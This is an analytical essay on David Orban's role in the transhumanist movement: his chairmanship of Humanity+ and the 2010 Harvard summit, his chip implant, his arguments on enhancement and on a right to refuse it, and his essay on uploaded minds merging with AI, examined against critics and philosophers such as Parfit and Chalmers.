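# David Orban in the transhumanist movement: Humanity+, human enhancement and the future of humans and AI

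## Orban, Humanity+ and the 2010 summit at Harvard

David Orban is an entrepreneur, investor and public speaker who in 2010 chaired Humanity+, the main international transhumanist organisation. Born in Budapest, Hungary, he studied physics at the universities of Milan and Padua and founded Questar, an Italian software publisher and distributor that gave rise to Startupbusiness, a social network for Italian start-ups. By 2010 he was also a founder and "Chief Evangelist" of WideTag, which built infrastructure for the internet of things (everyday objects connected to the internet), and an adviser to Singularity University, a California institution that teaches about fast-advancing technologies. A year later he was running dotSUB, a New York company that captioned and subtitled online video, and he has since invested widely in blockchain ventures. Most of this comes from biographies that he wrote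 or evidently supplied: his user profile on Science 2.0, the page *Who is David?* on his own website, and the introduction to *David Orban*, an interview by Danaylov (2011). That introduction follows the Science 2.0 profile so closely that it adds little independent confirmation.

### Transhumanism, the singularity and Humanity+

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Its advocates often aim well beyond medicine. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with several people who were also on the Humanity+ board, advertised the Harvard summit in *Join Us At H+ Summit at Harvard* (2010). The advertisement listed constraints that technology might remove, including "unchosen psychology" and "our confinement to the planet earth".

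Many transhumanists also expect a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. In *Machine Intelligence*, a Forbes report on a conference about the singularity, Myers (2009) defined it as the point at which machine intelligence both surpasses human intelligence and melds with it. A singularitarian is someone who expects the singularity and wants to help it go well. Danaylov, who interviews people on the subject, called Orban one of his favourites, and the two discussed humanity's chances of surviving the singularity.

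The usual argument for expecting a singularity starts from exponential growth. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, its best-known advocate, illustrated it in his Harvard keynote with the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its schedule, the project had finished about 1 per cent of the genome, and critics who assumed linear progress dismissed it. But the finished share was doubling every year, and seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100 (2⁷ = 128). To the objection that exponential curves flatten out, Kurzweil replied in *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking* that only a particular technology flattens. When engineers could shrink vacuum tubes no further, they moved to transistors, and computing had already made five such changes. His reply extrapolates from the history of one industry. It makes it plausible that computing will keep getting cheaper, but that alone would not produce a machine that outthinks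 people.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded Humanity+ in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association (WTA). The new name replaced the old one gradually. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, an affiliate, was already using the new name in January 2009, in *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009). Eleven months later, the notice of the next election, which the same affiliate posted as *January 2010 Humanity+ Board Elections* (2009), still referred to "the WTA's work".

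### From candidate to chairman

Orban was not among the directors elected in January 2009. A year later, he was one of ten candidates for six open seats. Any dues-paying member could run or vote. Voting lasted from 11 to 14 January 2010, and the five full terms ran from 18 January 2010 to 15 January 2012. In his statement to voters, published in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Candidates for the 2010-2012 Humanity+ Board of Directors seats* (2010), he wrote that the organisation was ready to "dramatically enlarge its membership". He proposed that it join conversations on Twitter, YouTube and Facebook, set goals that could be measured with online statistics, and tie the central body more closely to its local chapters. The statement focused on organising and contained very little about what transhumanists should believe.

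On 8 January, IEET (2010) announced that Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and the writers George Dvorsky and Mike Treder were stepping down after eight years, and that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel would chair the board in 2010. But by early June, Orban was signing himself "Chairman, Humanity+" in a preview of the Harvard conference. Either the plan changed or the chair passed from Goertzel to Orban that spring; notices and biographies from the period give no date for a handover. An undated biography on World Transformed also lists Goertzel as chairman, which would fit a term before or after Orban's.

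It is also unclear when Orban's chairmanship ended. Danaylov's introduction, posted on 22 November 2011, describes him as a former chairman who still sat on the board. However, the page was last modified in 2024, and its wording, "He is the was Chairman", looks like a half-finished correction, so the description may not date from 2011. If Orban had won one of the full terms, his seat expired in January 2012. IEET's *Vita-More and Goertzel re-elected to Humanity Plus Board* (2012) covers the election that April but names only the two IEET fellows who topped the poll, so it doesn't show whether Orban remained on the board. His own website lists him as a past chairman and current adviser. That page is undated but mentions a talk he gave in March 2018, so it dates from then or later.

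### The summit

The second H+ Summit, themed "Rise of the Citizen-Scientist", took place at Harvard's Science Center on 12–13 June 2010. The first had been held in the Los Angeles area the previous December. Humanity+ put on the Harvard summit with the Harvard College Future Society, a student club that Kevin Jain had started earlier that year, but accounts differ on which of them hosted it. The announcement on Boing Boing (2010) named Humanity+ as host, with the students cooperating. Dvorsky's *Speaking at the H+ Summit at Harvard, June 11-12* (2010) and Jain's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page reverse the roles. Orban thanked the students from the podium for "hosting and organizing". In his preview, *What to expect at the H+ Summit*, he described a couple of "very intense" months of preparation with Jain and Alex Lightman, the executive director of Humanity+.

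Advance notices put the number of speakers at anywhere from 40 to 60. The speakers included Kurzweil, Stephen Wolfram, who created the Wolfram|Alpha answer engine, and Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist who wants to reverse ageing. An early programme in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil to keynote "H+ Summit @ Harvard"* (2010) listed a talk by Orban on "Intelligence Augmentation, Decision Power, And The Emerging Data Sphere". It also listed Michael Smolens, then chief executive of dotSUB, which Orban would be running by the end of 2011. Apart from the keynotes, most talks got ten minutes. Orban wrote that he and his colleagues had kept them short "to generate maximum impact", with questions after every three or four speakers. Fifty ten-minute talks take more than eight hours, so the plan depended on everyone keeping to time.

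Orban made that his first point when he opened the conference. Bryan Bishop typed a rough transcript from the back of the room, Orban (2010), in *H+ Summit 2010 @ Harvard*. Orban's remarks were nearly all housekeeping and included no speech about the human future. He said the organisers would enforce the schedule aggressively and warned that anyone late back from lunch would miss the robot demonstration. He also promised surprise announcements, urged people to tweet and blog, and joked about Steve Jobs, whose recent product demonstration had gone wrong.

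Nobody at the summit would ask questions aloud. People would post them on Twitter with the tag #hplus, and Orban and Lightman would put them to the speakers. Orban explained that groups in Moscow, St Petersburg and Melbourne had gathered to follow the stream: "I want to give them the same opportunity that you have". The rule put his January platform into practice. He wanted the organisation to grow through local chapters and social media, so remote viewers had to count as participants, and a microphone in the hall would favour people who could afford the trip and a $300 ticket. The drawbacks were that people a few metres from a speaker had to type, and that the moderators chose which questions anyone heard. Gigantico's *H+ Summit @ Harvard* (2010) is a blogger's account of watching online after being unable to attend, and it picks out a talk by the television executive Robert Tercek as the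 most striking.

### What the critics got right

Friendly observers liked the summit's ambition. *Humanity+ Summit 2010 Coverage and Video* (2010), on the longevity site Fight Aging!, passed on praise for an "A-list group of speakers" and for the worldwide stream, and IEET's live notes on Kurzweil's keynote end by recording a standing ovation. The most detailed reporting came from an opponent, Ari Schulman, who covered both days for the blog of The New Atlantis (2010), a journal critical of transhumanism. Fight Aging! dismissed him and his colleagues as "deathists", meaning people content to let ageing go on killing, but one of its readers objected that the movement needed critics and that these were "pretty darn good".

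Schulman's best-supported complaint is about the summit's theme, citizen science. The first version on his blog was weak because it took "citizen" to mean a member of a nation. Lightman cleared this up in his opening talk, which divided research into big science such as the Apollo programme, small science in universities, and citizen science by amateurs, now helped by cheap instruments and the internet. But even in that sense, The New Atlantis's live coverage reported that only a handful of speakers would address the subject directly. The programme supports this. Orban's preview lists citizen science as one topic among many, from neuroscience to robotics, and his own announced talk was on something else. Kurzweil spoke about exponential growth and the brain. De Grey did suggest that amateurs could check and publicly correct press reports of anti-ageing "breakthroughs". Darlene Cavalier, who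 gave the talk closest to the theme, described amateur astronomers and insect-watchers. When Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that all this had little to do with transhumanism, she agreed in a reply under his post. On her own site, Science Cheerleader, she added that her definition of citizen science was not quite the same as the transhumanists'.

He also thought the event felt like "the regular meeting of a large club", with too much talk of internal business. The transcript of the second morning, Lightman (2010), supports this impression. Lightman opens with a World Cup score and asks who is feeling "two thumbs up"; Jain and his vice-president tell the story of their society and invite students elsewhere to start their own. The session then moves beyond club business when Orban introduces the premiere of an animation, made with Harvard biologists, of mitochondria, the structures that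 power a cell. The chatter weakened the summit as a showcase for outsiders but suited a recruiting meeting, which is closer to what Orban had promised the voters.

The worst failure was in the handling of questions. In his closing verdict for The New Atlantis, Schulman reported that the sessions ran about twenty minutes late throughout, that the organisers skipped every scheduled question period, and that the Twitter questions went unasked. People in the hall started shouting comments instead. Schulman may have exaggerated in saying "every", because the IEET notes on Kurzweil end with the words "Now for a Q&A with Alex Lightman", but they record no questions, and neither does Bishop's transcript of the keynote. If Schulman is even mostly right, remote participants in places like Moscow and Melbourne had no chance to take part in the discussion, although Orban had designed the arrangement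 to give them an equal voice. The timetable was to blame rather than Twitter, because the slots were so short that the late start and the trouble with speakers' Apple computers that Schulman noted on the first day used up the time set aside for discussion.

Other charges need more qualification. Schulman wrote that the word "ethics" came up for what he thought was the first time in the last talk of day one, when Goertzel said that AI raised important ethical questions but that he had no time for them. The New Atlantis's post adds that nobody else seemed to have time for them either. But *Day 2 Morning Liveblogging H+ Summit* (Scarlato, 2010) lists Hughes, Dvorsky and the philosopher Patrick Lin on the second day's programme, and Schulman wished that those three had been given longer. He also suggested that Humanity+ had lent its name to work the students did, which is hard to reconcile with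 Orban's account of the preparations and Jain's acknowledgement of help. He first captioned a photograph of Orban as Lightman, and corrected it in The New Atlantis after a reader wrote in. He was fair in other places, crediting the students with an impressive feat of logistics and noting that the programme included far more women than the previous year's Singularity Summit.

Schulman's remarks about scheduling reflected an objection to the whole enterprise. Schulman had enjoyed the beer, the shared lunches and the awkward conversations, and found it hard to believe that people who clearly enjoyed them too could want a posthuman world without them. A reader answered that people who upgrade themselves need not give up eating or talking, and that the change might be gradual enough to feel seamless. Schulman's objection is stronger against those who want a clean break with ordinary human life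 than against Orban, who describes technology and society as evolving together.

The 2010 Harvard summit is the only Humanity+ conference at which Orban's role is well documented. His later biography mentions keynotes at blockchain events in 2017 and 2018, but no other Humanity+ summit and no TransVision, the movement's older conference series. Humanity+ is still active and runs webinars and courses. According to its *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*, Natasha Vita-More, an artist and early advocate of transhumanism, was executive director until August 2024 and became president emeritus, and the board chose Edward Hudgins, a policy specialist and board member, to succeed her. Under Vita-More, the organisation held a summit in 2020 that drew 3,000 people.

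## Human enhancement and the chip under his skin

Orban's case for human enhancement, the use of technology to extend human abilities beyond what health requires, begins with a claim about what people already are. The website I Am Transhuman asks its contributors why they are "transhuman(ist)". Orban answered that "every human is a transhuman", because understanding our limits and overcoming them with technology is what defines the human condition, and because technology shapes us in turn "while we coevolve with it". Coevolution is his word for this influence in both directions. His answer amounts to an argument with three premises, the last of which he leaves unstated:

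1. Humans by nature use technology to overcome their limits.
2. Technology changes the humans who use it.
3. Anyone who overcomes limits with technology, and changes in doing so, is a transhuman.

It follows that every human is a transhuman.

The second premise has good evidence behind it. According to National Geographic, most prehistoric humans could digest milk only in infancy. Some began herding animals around 9,000 years ago, and genetic changes that kept the milk-digesting enzyme working for life then spread among them. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks puts the spread at up to 10 per cent per generation. An article in the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat gives an earlier example, the use of fire. Cooked food takes less energy to digest, and over the same long period the human gut shrank by 30 per cent while the brain grew from about 500 cm³ to 1,400 cm³. But natural selection produced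 these changes. Herders who could drink milk left more descendants, and no individual herder had to change. Someone who buys a device gains a new ability within a day and passes on no gene for it. Orban's word covers both processes, but the slow success of natural selection is weak evidence that rapid change through devices will go well.

On the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, Orban (2022) also wrote that our capacity to perceive and interpret reality depends on our instruments and our willingness to use them. Giacomo Tesio replied in the same thread, *"Generative AI" paper and talk by Alexandre Gefen* (2022), that Orban was confusing the model with the reality it describes. More usefully, he objected that instruments amplify only perception. In his view, interpretation remains human, historical and political, because what people make of what they see through a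 microscope depends on their culture. Tesio separates perception from interpretation too sharply, since writing and algebra changed what people could infer as well as what they could see. He is right, though, that an instrument does not determine what people should do with it.

### If everyone is transhuman

The third premise is the most problematic. If using tools is enough to make someone transhuman, a medieval ploughman was as transhuman as Ray Kurzweil, and the word no longer distinguishes a movement. Digital Trends objects that a similarly broad definition of "cyborg" would include tool-using animals, and proposes that the tool must be inside the body or firmly attached to it. The claim also doesn't justify any particular enhancement. It describes what people do, while transhumanism is a view about what they should do, and the brackets in "transhuman(ist)" conflate the two. A reader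 can therefore accept all three of Orban's premises and still reject the transhumanist programme. Sarewitz (2011), in *Can Technology Make You Better?*, accepts that people have enhanced themselves since the species emerged, but argues that improving individuals need not bring broad progress for humanity.

Orban's best reply would be to use the argument only against the objection that enhancement is unnatural. If humans have always remade themselves with tools, that objection fails, and the critic has to name an actual harm. A transhumanist is then someone who wants to continue the process deliberately, which gives the movement a meaning again. But each enhancement must then be justified on its own merits. The reply also does not address a point that Giovanni Biscuolo made in the Nexa thread. He wrote that working out what it means to be human is the highest task people can set themselves,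 but that transhumanists want to become "more than humans", a different aim that he thought would leave individuals with less autonomy. Orban answered neither critic in that thread.

### The chip and its uses

Orban's implant is an NFC (near-field communication) chip, which uses the same short-range radio technology as Apple Pay. The interviewers who discuss his chip don't name the model, but an early design, the xNT, gives an idea of the size. Hackaday (2013) described it as a glass capsule 2 mm wide and 12 mm long with 144 bytes of memory. Its creator, Amal Graafstra, had by then carried a radio tag in each hand for eight years.

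Such a chip has no battery and does nothing until a reader comes within a few centimetres. The reader produces a magnetic field that alternates 13.56 million times a second. This field induces enough current in a small coil inside the capsule to run the chip. The chip sends data by varying the load it places on the field, and the reader decodes the variations. At one byte per character, 144 bytes will hold a name, a telephone number and a web address, but not a photograph. A Bitcoin private key, the secret number that lets its holder spend the coins, takes 32 bytes.

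Ruffilli's interview for the newspaper La Stampa, *Technology generates the society of the future*, reported that the 53-year-old Orban used his chip as a business card, a house key and the password to a current account. In *I have a microchip under my skin*, an interview with the regional government of Lombardy (Regione Lombardia), Orban said that "in compatible environments" he could also pay for coffee or photocopies, book a meeting room or buy a train ticket. His examples were the Swedish railways and a Stockholm co-working space that the page calls "Happy Center", almost certainly the start-up hub Epicenter. *Essere Umani* (2022), an investigation by the Italian television programme Report, supports the railway example by showing a Swedish commuter whose chip carried a ticket bought in the railway's app. The Daily Hodl (2018) reported that about 3,000 Swedes had implants. For Italy,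 Orban said only that there "can be new spaces for experimentation".

In all these uses, the chip supplies a short piece of data and other equipment does everything else. A Motherboard reporter watched Patric Lanhed send one euro's worth of Bitcoin from an implant. He held a reader against his hand, software he had written with a colleague checked the key stored on the chip, and the two men watched a screen until the balance changed.

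Ninja Marketing, an Italian trade site, introduced Orban, apparently in early 2015, as the man the public knew as the first human with an implant for Bitcoin payments. That claim is doubtful, because CoinDesk's *Meet the Tiny Bitcoin Wallet that Lives Under Your Skin* reported in November 2014 that the Dutch entrepreneur Martijn Wismeijer had just had a chip put into each hand and was storing Bitcoin on them, and Ninja Marketing doesn't say when Orban got his. Chip implants in general are much older. The British scientist Kevin Warwick received one in 1998, and according to The Medical Futurist's *Everything You Need To Know Before Getting An RFID Implant*, it let a computer track him around his department.

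Storing a bank password this way is also questionable for a public speaker. Banbury, a researcher at Carleton University in Canada who studies people with implants and has implants herself, keeps no private data on her chip because she gives talks and interviews about it.

### A card in an unusual place

Orban told Regione Lombardia that he has the chip for much the same reason he keeps a 3D printer, Bitcoin miners and virtual-reality equipment at home. He thinks people find out what a technology is good for by trying it, making "100 mistakes" and risking looking stupid, and he wants schools, businesses and government offices to do the same. Zoltan Istvan, an American transhumanist who also has a chip, says in Gulf News' *Zoltan Istvan on transhumanism and the future of living longer* that it is convenient but also a way of saying "this is where humanity is headed".

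The chip in Orban's hand is convenient, but it extends no human ability. If it were set in a ring instead, he could still open his door, share his contact details and pay for coffee in Stockholm. The implant's only advantage is that he can't leave it at home. Epicenter's chief executive, Patrick Mesterton, quoted in The Daily Hodl, named convenience as the biggest benefit of implants. Andreas Sjöström, a technology executive who has an implant himself, was more critical in Technology and Society's *Microchipping People Is a "Bad Idea"* (2019), calling implants a "dead end" that adds no value. In Popular Science's *Why Did I Implant A Chip In My Hand?*, a journalist expected to need a newer chip by the time shops and underground stations accepted implants, and meanwhile had "mostly just a funny bulge". An outdated implant is also harder to replace than a bank card, which can be sent by post.

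Some implants can do more than Orban's chip. Report also interviewed Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with an antenna in his skull that turns colours into sound. The antenna lets him detect something he could not detect before, so it passes the test that Orban's chip fails. In the same programme Hannes Sjöblad, a biohacker from Epicenter, compared the ordinary human senses to a prison, but a passive chip in the hand does not extend those senses.

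The implant exposes a problem with both definitions of a transformed human. Orban holds that all tool users are transhuman, in which case the chip made him no more transhuman than the cards already in his wallet. Digital Trends prefers to count only tools inside the body. By that definition, a capsule holding a phone number makes someone a cyborg but a smartphone does not, even though the smartphone adds far more to what its owner can do. Orban's choice is easiest to defend as a demonstration, though he weakened that defense slightly by telling the Lombardy interviewer that people could try such technologies in public workshops without an implant.

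### Longer lives

A much longer healthy life would count as enhancement on almost any definition. The longevity site Live Forever Club lists two pieces by Orban on the subject that the think tank IEET carried: "Superhuman Health" (2015), a summary of a conference talk, and "We'll Live Forever and we'll Become Cyborgs" (2016), a translated interview from the magazine Panorama. The second title is bolder than his reasoning elsewhere and may be the magazine's wording. In *Le vite parallele nelle società degli upload*, an essay mainly about uploaded minds, Orban (2021) derives the wish for a longer life from the wish to keep experiencing the world directly, which explains why someone might want life extension but gives no reason to expect it.

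Interest in the field has grown faster than its results. The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) reported fewer than a hundred longevity clinics worldwide in 2013 and more than three thousand a decade later. It also described a prize of up to $81 million for developing, by 2030, a treatment that makes patients' muscles, brains and immune systems twenty years younger. In *Removing the pressure to rush*, Wood (2026) was still appealing for money to test combined rejuvenation treatments on middle-aged mice.

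Orban connects longevity with the limits of human adaptability, a problem he takes more seriously than many enthusiasts do. He told Ninja Marketing that each of us probably reaches such a limit sooner or later, and that longer lives increase the chances of pushing it back. But longer lives seem at least as likely to make the problem worse, because someone who lives to 120 has to adapt to more changes and can't count on retiring before the hardest of them. In a later interview, Orban quotes people who are glad to be retiring because they won't have to learn to use AI, an escape that life extension could take away.

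### People who cannot or will not adapt

In the Ninja Marketing interview, Orban said he wanted a tolerant society, with room both for radical experimenters and for people who refuse on personal or moral grounds. He did not want the planet to become a monoculture. In a 2016 interview with the newspaper supplement la Lettura, which IEET published in English, he again defended those who refuse. He argued that technological change, which once took generations, now happens within a lifetime, so people need a guaranteed right "to live in a world to which they are unable to adapt". The alternative, he said, was what happened to the American Indians: "we didn't recognize their rights, and killed them all".

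The comparison is factually wrong, since millions of Native Americans are alive today, and it suggests a different danger from the one he had in mind. Settlers wanted land, and adapting did not save the people who lived on it. The Cherokee had a written constitution and a newspaper when the United States expelled them in the 1830s. If this history is a guide, people who stay unenhanced will need secure property and political power as well as tolerance.

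In the Nexa thread, Tesio raised the related worry that oppressive systems have always rested on redefining who is human. "Always" is too strong, but Orban does define humans as beings who overcome their limits with technology, and a hostile reader could conclude that people who decline to do so are less human. His definition is broad enough to avoid that conclusion, because someone who refuses an implant still reads, cooks and wears clothes, and so remains as transhuman as anyone else.

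By the time he spoke to Ruffilli, Orban thought that wealth had largely solved the problem. Technology has made us richer, he said, so modern societies can afford to let everyone live as they want, "even without technology". But in the same answer he observed that an illiterate person could play a role in society a hundred years ago and that this is now unthinkable. Rich countries feed and house people who cannot read, but they have not kept open the jobs and offices that such people could once hold. A rich society could likewise support people who live without technology and still have no role for them.

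In reply to worries about access, Orban told Regione Lombardia that all new technologies are elitist at first and then spread, as mobile phones did, until even homeless people have them. That is a fair answer for people who want a technology and cannot yet afford it. But the spread makes refusal even harder for those who do not want it, because a bank or tax office can stop serving people without phones once nearly everyone has one.

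In *The Right to Non-Adoption*, a 2026 interview for the magazine Le Scienze MIND, Orban now concedes most of this. He notes that the state already requires people to use electronic platforms for their taxes, and that those who can't must rely on others. He expects effective cognitive enhancements to become "ordinary and expected" in the same way. Writing took centuries to become a mass skill and computing took a generation, but these tools could become pervasive within a few years, too fast for people to adapt gradually. Society will then have to either accept that some people are marginalised or recognise a right to non-adoption, which he also calls a right to cognitive disconnection and biological continuity.

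For public services such a right is feasible. A government can keep paper forms and staffed counters, and his point about wealth applies, because the cost is modest. The right is harder to guarantee at work. When a Wisconsin company offered its staff implants in 2017 (Fortune, 2017), about fifty accepted, and the others could easily refuse because a card does the same job. But if an implant let one accountant do the work of three, the firm would not need to force anyone, because it could hire the accountants who had it. Refusing an enhancement is therefore easy while it does little and becomes harder once it works well, which is when a right to refuse would matter most.

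Existing proposals for "neurorights", legal protections for the mind, cover only part of this. Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation for responsible innovation, lists cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Il Sole 24 Ore adds equal access and protection against discrimination based on brain data. These rights would help someone whose employer wanted to read their brain signals, or someone who could not afford a device. None of them clearly helps a worker who loses a job to an enhanced competitor, and Orban does not explain how the right he proposes would help that worker.

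He also doubts that many people would use it. In the 2021 essay, Orban predicted that people who kept to biological life, for religious reasons for example, would rapidly dwindle in number because the alternative would be impossible to resist. Their freedom would be intact if they changed their minds because the new life was better, but not if they gave in because they could no longer earn a living or see a doctor. Counting how many people switched would not show which had happened. In the 2026 interview, Orban also urges Europe to set up zones with suspended rules, modelled on Shenzhen in the 1980s, so that neurotechnology can develop "at speed". That makes the second outcome more likely, because by his own account speed leaves people too little time to adapt.

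## Uploaded minds and merging with AI

The new life that Orban expected people to find irresistible begins with mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a brain's working state into a computer so that the mind runs there. He described it in his two-page essay, whose title means "Parallel lives in the societies of uploads", in the January 2021 issue of the Italian magazine Formiche. Orban supposes that a working copy of the brain and its state of consciousness is possible and asks what people would do with it, without discussing scanners or computing power.

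### From one copy to a merged mind

Orban starts, as he does in his case for longer lives, from the wish to go on experiencing the world directly. Uploading could extend that experience across space as well as time, because a mind that runs as software can run on several machines at once. One instance of a person could stay in Budapest while another crossed the Pacific.

On its own this achieves little, since the instance in Budapest would remember nothing of the Pacific. Orban writes that parallel lives will satisfy the original wish only if the instances can merge their states of consciousness. If five instances each lived for a year and then merged, one person would have five years of memories after one calendar year. He doesn't discuss what happens if the instances disagree when they merge. If one has married and another has taken religious vows, the merged mind must drop one commitment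 or live with both, so each instance has something to lose by merging.

Once the technique exists, Orban sees no reason to restrict it to instances of one person. Different people could merge, partly or completely, and the boundary of the individual would become a far more fluid "membrane". People who lived that way would find today's existence isolated. The nearest real case suggests that linking brains need not loosen the boundary so much. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan were born with joined brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes. They are still two people. As a child, one liked ketchup, and the other tried to scrape the taste off her own tongue while her sister was eating it.

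The last step is merging with AI. Orban concedes that merging with non-human minds will test what people find acceptable, even after merging between humans has become normal. But he thinks keeping the two kinds of mind apart would be worse. It would be "a kind of apartheid of the substrates of self-consciousness" (a substrate is the material a mind runs on), and he thinks it would make human society diverge and fragment.

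The comparison is poor. Under apartheid, a white minority government denied the black majority the vote and drove people off their land. That domination was what made apartheid wrong, and it is absent when two groups live separately with equal rights. Orban also leaves out the possibility that human and artificial minds could trade, argue and work together without sharing a consciousness, as people do now. Merging would not prevent fragmentation either, because groups that merged with different AIs could grow apart.

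Others have imagined the split as a success. In *Import AI 427*, Clark (2025) summarised a "protopian" essay in which uploading becomes possible and humanity deliberately partitions itself, with people free to choose whether to merge with machines. A tax on computing pays for an enormous welfare system, and someone has already solved AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend. Orban's merger needs well-disposed AIs at least as much, since a person who merges with a hostile mind can't separate from it. In *Ten Years Later*, a post about re-releasing his 2015 book on AI, Orban concedes that the book took for granted that advanced intelligences would value cooperation.

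### The fading original

By this stage each individual is a group of uploads, some human in origin and some artificial. The artificial share keeps growing because, Orban writes, adapting to such a complex society will require it. Eventually the original person is only a vanishing fraction of the group and is "for all practical purposes, dead". Orban adds that it will be hard to say when this happens.

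Orban gives no figures, so the following are invented for illustration. Anna's upload merges with three other human uploads of the same size. Every year the group adds AI components equal to a quarter of its current size. After n years the human-derived share is 1/1.25ⁿ, or 0.8ⁿ, and Anna's share is a quarter of that.

| Years after merging | Size of group (Anna's upload = 1) | Human-derived share | Anna's share |
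|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 25% |
| 5 | 12 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 37 | 11% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 347 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

After twenty years, an observer from today would call Anna immortal, because the being they met would be flourishing and would remember her childhood. Orban would conclude from the last column that she is dead.

The shares alone don't show who is right. In this example the group has kept everything of Anna's and added to it. Nobody says that a child has died because, by the age of eighty, her childhood memories are a small part of the total. But if the group had a fixed capacity, each year's AI components might overwrite a fifth of what was there. Anna's share of the group would be the same as in the first case, but after twenty years only about 1 per cent of her own memories and traits would survive, and "dead" would be a fair description. It may also be fair if the group keeps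 everything of hers in storage but never acts on it. Orban's conclusion depends on which of these cases he means, and the essay doesn't specify.

He ends with the paradox that people today know death only from watching others die, while people in the upload society, whom a present-day reader would consider immortal, will experience it directly and gradually. That can be true only of the early stages. Anna might notice herself fading in year five, but by year twenty, in the overwriting version, the person noticing would be almost entirely someone else.

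### Is a copy the same person?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit worked through very similar cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body, and supposed that either half could carry his memories and character. If only one transplant worked, we would say that he had survived. Now suppose both work:

1. If the original person is identical to A and also to B, then A and B are identical to each other.
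2. They are not, because A can be asleep in Milan while B is awake in Tokyo.
3. Nothing favours A over B, so the original is identical to neither.
4. Yet his relation to A is exactly what it would have been if B's operation had failed, and then he would have survived.

Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. It consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person from one day to the next. These chains can lead to two successors at once, and they can be stronger or weaker.

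If Parfit is right, Orban's early steps are defensible. Parfit imagined a smaller version of them, in which he divides his mind for ten minutes near the end of a physics exam, works through two calculations separately, and then reunites the halves and remembers both. Orban's instances stay separate for years, which gives them time to become different people before they merge.

Many philosophers reject the conclusion. IAI's *How transhumanism dangerously ignores human nature* reports a debate in which Susan Schneider, a philosopher and former enthusiast, called uploading a "philosophical error" and told the audience that they would not survive it. The usual argument is that copying a thing does not move it. If a scanner left the brain intact, the biological person and the copy would go on to live separate lives. Almost nobody would then agree to be killed because the copy was running well.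 Parfit considered a case like this and held that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. His logic is hard to fault, but readers who cannot believe the result have some reason to doubt the step from "identity is not what matters" to "a copy is good enough".

Orban's ending fits Parfit's theory better than his opening does. Parfit also imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. The patient is plainly Parfit at first and plainly not Parfit by the end, but no single cell makes the difference. Anna is in the same position in the overwriting version, which is why nobody could name the year of her death. She therefore has good reason to care what happens to the group next year, but very little reason to care what happens to it in year twenty. The essay starts with a person who wants to keep experiencing the world, and each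 step it takes from there is attractive, but by the end that person no longer experiences anything of the world it describes.

### Would an upload be conscious?

None of this helps Anna if the computer has no experiences. Orban admits that he starts from very strong assumptions, but replies that everyday life requires assumptions just as strong. He directly experiences only his own consciousness, yet he doesn't doubt that other people are conscious. He also accepts by convention, without proof, that a night's sleep isn't a complete death followed by a new beginning.

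The comparison with other people is weaker than he suggests. Each of us directly experiences only our own consciousness, but other people resemble us in body, brain and ancestry as well as in what they say. An upload would share our behaviour and the organisation of our brains but none of our biology, and the dispute is over whether that is enough to infer that it is conscious.

The best argument that copying the brain's functions is enough for consciousness comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour cannot change, including what they report. If the finished chip brain has no experiences, then either they all vanished with one neuron, or they faded while the person went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both implausible.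 The philosopher John Searle objected to the general approach, arguing that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. His comparison works only if consciousness is a physical product like rain, rather than something like arithmetic, which a computer really does perform, and nobody has shown which it resembles.

Orban expects future civilisations to look back on such questions as the clumsy efforts of children. But a society of uploads with no inner life would look back the same way, with the same confidence. People around them would have to decide how to treat them without knowing whether they had an inner life. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) describes this dilemma for AI generally. If we treat AI systems as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests, but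 if we don't, we may commit grave wrongs against them.

Chalmers's argument also requires an exact functional copy, and researchers are a long way from making one of a human brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a wiring map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses (the connections between neurons), along with recordings of some 75,000 neurons. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Scientists finished the wiring map of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a simulation based on it to a virtual body that walked, groomed and fed. However, separate software worked out the leg movements, and the simulated neurons were simplified units that did not learn. Wiring maps also leave out a lot. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons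 of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but modellers still struggle to reproduce the worm's behaviour from it. Uploading a person would also require capturing the strength of each connection and the chemistry that changes it, because much of a person's memory is stored there.

### Whether anyone could decline

Orban's prediction that the biological population will dwindle raises the question of whether people would face pressure to upload, as they already may with milder enhancements. People usually judge a new technology by asking those who have tried it, but a perfect upload of a cheerful person would report being cheerful whether or not it felt anything. If nine-tenths of humanity had uploaded and all recommended it, the rest would have learned only that uploads behave like satisfied people. If the scan destroyed the brain, anyone who regretted uploading would also be unable to go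 back.

People make irreversible choices that they cannot test, such as having a child, and those choices can still be free if there is a liveable alternative. Copying uploads would make the alternative, staying biological, less liveable. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that employers would copy the most productive uploads until wages fell close to the cost of running one more. A biological lawyer would then have to earn enough for food and housing while competing with a thousand copies of the best lawyer in the country, who need neither.

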